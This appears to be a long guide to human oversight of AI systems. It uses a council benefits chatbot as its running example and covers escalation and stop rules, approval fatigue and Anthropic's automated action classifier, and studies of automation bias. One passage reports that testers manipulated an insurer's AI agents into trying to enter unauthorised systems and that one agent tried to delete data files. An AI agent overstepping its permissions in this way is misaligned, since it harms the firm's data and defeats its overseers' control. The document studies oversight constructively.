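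The council's chatbot could fail in the same way. A user who writes "I've been at my sister's since Tuesday" may be homeless, but no word in that sentence would set off a simple filter. A trigger based on frustration misses the user who calmly accepts a wrong answer. Confidence scores help with low-confidence answers but miss wrong answers that score high.

Alerts based on facts that do not depend on the model's assessment of itself can close some of these gaps. The EDPS describes a welfare system that should alert an operator when a person's income records conflict with the income they declared, or when someone reports hardship without documents to prove it. The council could likewise require a handover whenever a user mentions a court date or a decision letter, however simple the question looks. This rule will still miss some cases, and to find out how many, reviewers have to read conversations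 that set off no alert.

### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before each action, which is a form of prior approval. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers describe the result as "approval fatigue", meaning that people gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

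Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

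Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier, a program that allows or blocks actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it had let through, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for replacing the permission requests. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and developers may take more care with their own code. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they do not explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. More importantly, the experiment compared responses to dangerous commands only, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

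In August 2026, Anthropic made this automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code can go back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that reviewing plans prevents more harm, because some users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

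As users gain experience with an AI agent, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic examined this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, Blockchain News reports. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

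This could reflect growing skill, but there are more ordinary explanations. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been changing the settings to suit themselves. The figures show how experienced users behave, but not whether they interrupt at the right moments.

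### Limits fixed in advance

If people cannot usefully approve every action, they can decide beforehand what the agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues for this with the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well do the work herself. If she only checks summaries now and then, she may not learn that the agent has shared confidential results too freely until several journalists have them.

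Baum and colleagues propose that a human overseer set out rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions before the agent starts. The agent works within these limits and calls on the overseer when an escalation condition applies. The overseer must then step in, so the proposal adds to live intervention rather than replacing it. Afterwards, the overseer inspects what the agent did and revises the limits for next time.

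A manager delegates to a human assistant in much the same way, but can leave more unsaid. The assistant knows from experience that unpublished findings are confidential, and the manager can check in conversation that the assistant has understood. Neither that knowledge nor that check is reliable with an AI agent, so Baum and colleagues conclude that its instructions must spell out commitments that a colleague would take for granted.

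The approach can fail if the leader forgets to include a rule, or words it so that the software applies it differently from how she meant it. It can also fail if the agent breaks a rule, or if she misses the breach when she inspects the logs. Baum and colleagues recognise all these kinds of failure, and discuss the risk that written limits create an illusion of control. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test how well such limits work.

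Withholding a password or permission from an AI agent is safer than giving the agent written instructions not to use it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers at a large life insurance company could manipulate the company's AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents were not authorised to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB suggests limits of this sort, including keeping agents away from payment systems unless a person carries out the transaction, and requiring two people to authorise transactions above a certain value.

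Suppose the council later turns its chatbot into an agent that can fill in claim forms. It could let the agent save a draft but give it no way to submit or withdraw a claim. The user would submit the form, and a change of bank details would go to an adviser. Only a few consequential steps would then need human approval, and nobody would have to click "allow" each time the agent opened a page.

### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

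Some financial regulators now doubt that checking individual outputs is an adequate control. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that Bank of England and FSB executives considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. On this view, a bank that uses generative AI should make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as it would have before it had the technology.

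One reason is the growing number and speed of automated actions. At meetings in late 2025, representatives of banks and insurers told the Bank of England that the use of agents was challenging the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). In February, members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a forum of firms and other experts, raised the concern that agents may make decisions too quickly for traditional escalation to keep up (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

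Stopping the system can also do damage. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the June meeting, some members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also holds up payments across the financial system. Members also observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere, and suggested more use of exercises that simulate failures. These are the members' opinions, not Bank policy.

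The same institutions still support human oversight. The FSB's final report, published in October, keeps human oversight as one of twelve voluntary practices, to be applied in proportion to a system's risks, complexity and autonomy. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a speaker who described the Bank of England's own approach to AI as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human somewhere in the loop.

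The evidence against human approval is also strongest when people review a long series of brief requests, nearly all of them harmless, as Anthropic's testers did. An adviser who spends six minutes on a drafted answer about someone's right to housing support has a different task, with more information and time. That adviser will still miss errors, but the 13.6% figure is a poor guide to how many.

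Making a senior manager accountable for the whole service does not replace the adviser either. That manager has good reason to pay for testing, keep the source material current and staff the handover desk, but will not notice in time that a particular user has been locked out of her home. Overall accountability also does not satisfy laws that require a person to consider an individual decision.

The regulators' criticism is most persuasive where firms rely on approval instead of making the system safe. The FSB says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, and it advises firms to investigate overseers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. If the council's advisers send out all 2,700 drafts a month unaltered, someone should check whether the drafts are good enough to need no changes.

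## Assigning roles, authority and escalation routes

An organisation that appoints an "AI supervisor" still has to decide what that person should look for, what they may do about it, and who covers for them when they are ill. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. The participants had 20 minutes and knew they were supposed to find grading errors. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One of the four needs they expressed afterwards was a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks.

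### Six roles

The council with the benefits chatbot could divide the work among six roles. The details are an illustration.

| Role | Duty | Information | Power to act | Deputy | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner (head of benefits) | Answers for the whole service; sets its limits, staffing and budget | Incident log, review results, waiting times | Restrict, suspend, restart or end the service | Deputy head of benefits | Chief executive |
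| Operator (duty adviser) | Takes over live conversations and approves drafts | Full transcript and reason for the alert | Correct or withhold an answer; block a topic; suspend the service | Second adviser on the rota | Owner |
| Reviewer | Reads past conversations and looks for patterns | Transcripts, the chatbot's sources, earlier findings | Have staff contact a user; block a topic; suspend the service | Another trained reviewer | Owner |
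| Subject expert (senior benefits officer) | Decides whether an answer is correct | Current rules, the disputed answer and its source | Declare an answer wrong and order a correction | A second specialist | Head of legal services |
| Technical maintainer | Finds and fixes causes; keeps logs, alerts and the stop button working | Logs and a history of changes | Undo a change; suspend the service | On-call engineer | Head of IT |
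| Independent checker (internal auditor) | Tests whether the oversight works | Any record, including overruled recommendations | Demand a written reply; take findings to councillors | External auditor | Councillors' audit committee |

The operator and the reviewer can both stop the chatbot, although neither is senior, because they are likely to see harm first. If they needed a manager's signature, the chatbot would keep giving harmful answers until the manager responded. Their deputies need the same system access and powers so that oversight continues when they are away.

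In a small organisation, one person can fill several of these roles, so a subject expert could also review conversations. But the independent checker shouldn't assess their own work or report to the owner, who has an interest in a good result. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that people in supervisory roles should serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't become too close to the institutions they supervise.

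### How the EU code of practice divides responsibility

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code for companies that develop models such as those behind chatbots. Its rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, do not apply to a council that merely uses a chatbot. They do offer a way to check whether the council's list has gaps. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four responsibilities that providers must allocate. The council's nearest equivalents are approximate:

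- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the organisation manages risk. At the council, this falls to the chief executive and the audit committee.
- **Risk ownership** means managing the risks themselves, which is the accountable owner's job.
- **Risk support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and tracking whether their measures work. The maintainer, the subject expert and the reviewers share this work.
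- **Risk assurance** means giving senior management independent evidence that the arrangements are adequate. This is the independent checker's job.

"Risk oversight" in the code is therefore a senior management function, not the job of someone who reads chatbot conversations. The code has no close equivalent to the operator, because it covers how a company manages its models rather than individual conversations.

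The comparison also shows that the six roles are incomplete without somebody above the owner. If the head of benefits refuses to pay for a second adviser, the operators need to know who can reconsider that decision. The code requires providers to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

### Filling in an oversight template

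Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees a system and how. It begins with the task that the AI system performs. For the council, the entries might read:

- **Task:** explain benefits and appeals. The main risks are missed claims, missed deadlines and emergencies that nobody notices.
- **AI system:** a chatbot that answers from council documents. It may use outdated pages or miss an indirect mention of homelessness.
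- **People:** residents, who often cannot tell whether an answer is right, and advisers, who can.
- **Organisation:** advisers work on weekdays from nine to five, while the chatbot runs all the time.

The rest of the template covers the oversight itself, with separate entries for the real-time, systemic and compliance layers.

| Heading | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight task | Prevent harm in single conversations | Find and remove repeated faults | Check that the council meets its legal duties and its own rules |
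| Technology | Alert queue and stop button | Searchable logs and a fault register | Reports on response times and records |
| Personnel | Operators | Reviewers, subject expert, maintainer | Independent checker |
| Organisation | Daily rota with a named deputy | Weekly meeting led by the owner | Quarterly report to the audit committee |
| Monitor | Alerts and drafts, throughout office hours | Past conversations and complaints, every week | Incident records, every quarter |
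| Assess risk | Could this user come to harm before help arrives? | How many users received the same bad answer? | Has the council broken a duty or a promise? |
| Decide | Operator | Subject expert on the facts; owner on changes to the service | Independent checker |
| Intervene | Take over, correct the answer or block the topic | Correct the source and contact affected users | Demand a correction by a set date |

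Gaube and colleagues suggest listing the ways the oversight technology itself could fail. If the council's alert software breaks down, the operator sees an empty queue, just as they would on a quiet morning. The maintainer could guard against this by sending a test alert at the start of each shift.

The table also shows that reviewers and the independent checker might both notice slow handovers. Each could assume the other will deal with them. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied the template to an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. The system makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, especially if English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the applicant's score. A hiring manager oversees individual scores, a technician watches for problems across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether reported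 problems are unfair.

According to Gaube and colleagues, documenting the roles and decision thresholds revealed that responsibility could become diffused between two of the designated overseers. They do not say which two, but their completed template shows how it could happen. The technician and the compliance officer may each stop the system at their own discretion. The technician might report a drop in scores for non-native speakers and wait for a ruling on fairness, while the compliance officer waits for better figures and the hiring manager continues to reject applicants.

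The remedy is to name one person who must act when a problem reaches a given threshold, even if others are also allowed to. In the council's case, the owner must respond if more than one handover in ten takes longer than five minutes.

Gaube and colleagues also completed the template for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises suggest that the template helps people notice gaps in a plan, but they do not show that organisations using it prevent more harm.

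### A sample escalation and stop rule

The levels, times and numbers in this sample rule are examples, which the council would need to adjust to its own staff and risks.

| Level | Example | Required action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Wrong opening hours | Maintainer corrects the source within five working days | Reviewer |
| 2. Moderate | A wrong general rule that could delay a claim | Subject expert checks it within one working day; staff contact affected users within five | Subject expert |
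| 3. Serious | A wrong appeal deadline, or a level 2 fault in ten or more conversations | Whoever finds it blocks the topic immediately; subject expert checks it within two working hours; staff contact affected users the same day | Accountable owner |
| 4. Emergency | Homelessness tonight, violence or thoughts of suicide | Operator takes over within five minutes, calls emergency services if a life is in danger, and informs the owner within an hour | Operator on duty |

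The rule continues:

1. **Choosing a level.** Anyone who is unsure between two levels uses the higher one. Only the person who decides at that level may lower it.
2. **Stopping.** Any operator, reviewer or maintainer may block a topic or suspend the whole chatbot without permission. Nobody will penalise them for a stop made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary.
3. **Restarting.** Only the accountable owner or their deputy may restart the service. The subject expert must first approve the corrected answers, and the maintainer must test them.
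4. **Silence.** If the person who should decide does not reply in time, the case passes to their deputy. A blocked topic stays blocked until somebody decides.
5. **Overruling.** A manager who rejects an overseer's recommendation must give a written reason. No manager may forbid an operator to call emergency services when a life is in danger.
6. **Recording.** The log shows who raised the case and when, what they saw, what they recommended, who decided and why, what staff told the user, and when the service resumed. It includes cases in which the council decided to do nothing.

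Stopping this service is easier than restarting it because an unnecessary stop usually does less damage than a harmful answer. A stop still disrupts the service, so the council needs a fallback page with forms, telephone numbers and fixed answers. The council can also stop only part of the service. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a single AI output, while the clinical lead can suspend the system for the affected conditions only.

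The council's advisers cannot stop the AI system at midnight, so someone else must be able to. This could be the on-call engineer, provided the staff of the emergency housing line have the engineer's number.

Suppose a reviewer discovers on a Tuesday morning that the chatbot told a user he had three months to appeal, when the limit is one month. She blocks the topic at 10.05, so the chatbot answers questions about appeals with a fixed text and a telephone number. The subject expert confirms the mistake by 11.30. The maintainer traces it to an old leaflet and finds 14 other users who received the same answer. Staff telephone all of them that afternoon, and two have less than a week left to appeal. The owner restores the topic on Thursday, after the expert and the maintainer have checked the new answers.

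### Authority on paper in Poland and Australia

A written power to override does not help if managers discourage its use, as some did at Poland's public employment service, fearing scrutiny from higher authorities. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used a program that sorted job seekers into categories that determined how much support each person received. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category.

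Escalating concerns through those managers would have achieved nothing. The service's leadership could have told offices that it expected some overrides, and then looked into offices that reported none.

Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS considers that they had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. Many skipped a proper review to meet their volume targets, and more authority would have helped little while those targets stayed the same. The council could repeat this mistake by judging its advisers on how many drafts they approve per hour.

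### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's operator was watching television on her phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both the operator's conduct and the arrangements under which she worked.

The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as one. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of her earlier movement at each change. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to then delay braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to take over. But the software did not alert the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted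 emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's own.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the pedestrian or reduced the force of the impact. The actual operator was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

Uber had removed a safeguard against this about five months earlier. Its test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB noted that the second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to record events on a tablet.

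Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, so the company could have discovered the problem by watching the recordings, but supervisors said they rarely did. The company could not document how often it made spot checks, and said the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

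A check triggered by a complaint will miss an operator whom nobody reports, and an operator who works alone has no colleague in the car to report her. The 18 violations were also a warning about the working arrangements, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager to act on it, and the head of operations handled safety as well.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a suspension of testing.

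### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is about who made a decision and whether they overruled the people who had examined the evidence. The attacker killed eight people. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's abuse detection had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

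OpenAI says that the human reviewers who then examined the account considered whether the user had broken its policies and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. The company closed the account but judged that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. Its letter to the Canadian government does not name the person who made that decision.

Bond reports for the US broadcaster NPR that thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence, that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, then overruled them, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. In the same report, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the original decision. He says the investigators and the legal department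 report to him, and denies that public relations played any role.

Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The litigation began in March, when the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). The province of British Columbia also sued in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

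Under OpenAI's revised referral criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the company promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

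But a lower threshold will lead to more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone, and OpenAI cites users' privacy as a reason for caution. The company wrote in February 2026 that it had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier, so part of this work may have preceded the shooting. An organisation that lowers its threshold should therefore reopen recent cases that fell just short of the old one. OpenAI's letter does not mention such a review.

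The dispute is a reason for the council to decide in advance who may overrule an operator, and to keep communications staff out of the decision. It also shows why the log should record the original recommendation as well as the outcome. From the entry "account closed, no referral" alone, an independent checker could not tell whether the reviewers had seen no danger or a manager had overruled them.

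### Blame and the "moral crumple zone"

The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish's work when they warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

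The Uber operator is a disputed example. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that her loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips along the test route, and finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named her as the cause. Arizona prosecutors had already said Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

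She could probably have prevented this death, and she chose to watch a show, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would look away, even if it could not know which ones. The term "moral crumple zone" would fit more clearly if the Polish employment service blamed an adviser for a wrong category that her manager had forbidden her to change.

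*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares organisations' careless talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system look safe without showing what the person achieves. The paper quotes the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is any evidence of that effect. The council would fail this test if it advertised that "trained staff oversee every conversation" when staff read only a sample. It could truthfully say that advisers approve answers about a person's own eligibility, and that nobody checks general information before the user sees it.

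Organisations can also change how they investigate failures. The EDPS recommends looking for root causes in the design of the tools, the alert thresholds and the lines of communication. If an operator misses an alert, the investigator should ask how many other alerts arrived that hour and whether the procedure made clear what to do. The council could require that, before anyone considers discipline, investigators establish what the overseer could see, what they had the power to do and how much time they had.

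Overseers also need a way to hand responsibility back. Suppose an adviser tells the owner that there are now too many drafts for her to read properly. The owner should have to reply in writing within a few days and add staff, restrict the chatbot or accept the risk under their own name. If a bad answer then gets through, the record shows who knew about the overload and who could have reduced it.

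An operator who watches television on duty is still at fault. But Uber had dismissed nine people for using their phones before the Tempe crash, and it kept just one operator in each car, with supervisors who rarely watched the videos.

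## How often human reviewers miss AI errors, and why

How often people miss an AI system's mistakes varies with the type of mistake and the reviewer's expertise. In one experiment, reviewers caught 82% of simple slips but 31% of errors that required understanding a rule. Other experiments found large differences between novices and experts. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another, but the experiments do show what makes misses more likely.

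### Wrong suggestions and missing alerts

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

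*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study, reports that radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category for a mammogram about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group had just five people, who had worked for more than 15 years on average.

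The radiologists never read a mammogram without a suggestion, so part of the drop may come from losing correct help rather than from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real systems make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even senior radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

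Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked less closely at these cases. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. But if a council uses software to flag suspicious chatbot conversations, its reviewers may similarly skim the ones without a flag.

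A third experiment was closer to conversation review because it used written cases. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with a right or wrong AI estimate of cancer risk. Wrong estimates badly misled residents in their first three years but had almost no effect on those in their fourth and fifth.

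| Participants | What they had to choose | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | BI-RADS category | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | BI-RADS category | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | BI-RADS category | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
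| Advanced residents | Next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The experiments differ too much to compare the two groups of rows directly. Within each experiment, though, more experienced people were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Errors that take knowledge to catch

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 online workers as participants, most of them without specialist knowledge. They saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI" beside it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures to imitate mistakes that language models make. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

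Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules, although the rules were on every screen. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but it took specialist knowledge to see that, and only 21% of participants accepted the figure.

A reviewer who doesn't know benefits law would probably do equally badly with the council's chatbot. She would notice a garbled telephone number but not an answer that was out of date because a rule changed in April, and she might change an answer that was right.

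To test the effect of extra work, the experiment also required half the participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors, the result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. Whether the extra work does harm therefore depends on which mistake is more serious. If a missed error could make a user lose her appeal, it is better to make reporting errors easy. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group judge the answers and another correct them. At the council, the reviewer could mark an answer as doubtful with one click and leave the correction to the subject expert.

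About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with favourable views missed more errors. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth had no meaningful effect, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors came from trusting the AI rather than from the difficulty of the task.

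### Overriding good and bad advice alike

Overseers can also reject advice too readily. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

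The professionals followed both AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still affected whom the professionals favoured. Working alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

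In the EU Policy Lab's summary (2025) of the study, the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for overseers who have a reason to put performance first, as these participants did. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants did, so nobody gained by rejecting discriminatory advice. The generic AI was also the more accurate predictor in the researchers' own checks.

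Employers can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 volunteers took part in this stage, so it shows that the conflict exists but not how common it is. The finding is a reason for the council to give advisers a written list of grounds for overriding a draft, including unfairness.

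Experts can undervalue good advice in other fields too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology study in which AI predictions did not improve average performance, because radiologists gave them too little weight. Oversight should therefore be judged by whether overseers reject wrong outputs more often than right ones, since a high override rate is no better evidence of good oversight than a low one.

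### When a person improves on the AI

Adding a reviewer doesn't automatically make a system more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. Values near 0.2 count as small and values near 0.5 as medium.

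People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

One of the studies Vaccaro and colleagues include used an AI system that was 73% accurate at two different tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

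Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis of generative AI, which writes text and creates images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so some errors by the agents may remain.

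Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that the council could divide the work so that the chatbot finds the relevant rule and the adviser establishes the facts of the user's case.

These averages don't show whether oversight is worthwhile, because they treat all errors in a given task alike. An adviser who spoils a few good answers may still be valuable if she stops one that would have made a family lose its home. AI help can also be beneficial overall despite the danger of wrong advice. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard system of two readings, and raised no more false alarms. To find out whether its advisers improve the drafts, the council would need to compare the drafts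 with the final answers and count both the good answers the advisers spoiled and the bad ones they fixed.

### Deference to the output

Reviewers miss errors for at least three reasons. The first is that an answer already in front of them influences their judgement, even when they are paying attention. People seem to defer to confident advice in general, not just to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

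People can still defer to an AI after trying to check its answers. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from the language model GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who looks for evidence that an answer is right can often find something that seems to support it.

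How hard an output is to check may matter more than how busy the reviewer is, and extra time will not help much if she has no way to check the answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that the bias also appears when people have only one task, possibly because the output is complicated to verify. It describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, since people under pressure relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others.

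### Declining attention

Reviewers can also miss errors because their attention is divided. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people who monitored automated systems and found that monitoring suffers when other tasks compete for attention, in experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not fix the problem. An adviser who watches the alert queue while answering the telephone faces this risk.

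Long stretches of uneventful work have a similar effect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, perhaps because they lost concentration or learned to expect harmless requests. To limit fatigue, EU rules require airport staff who screen X-ray images to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous work. The best interval for reading conversations could be quite different.

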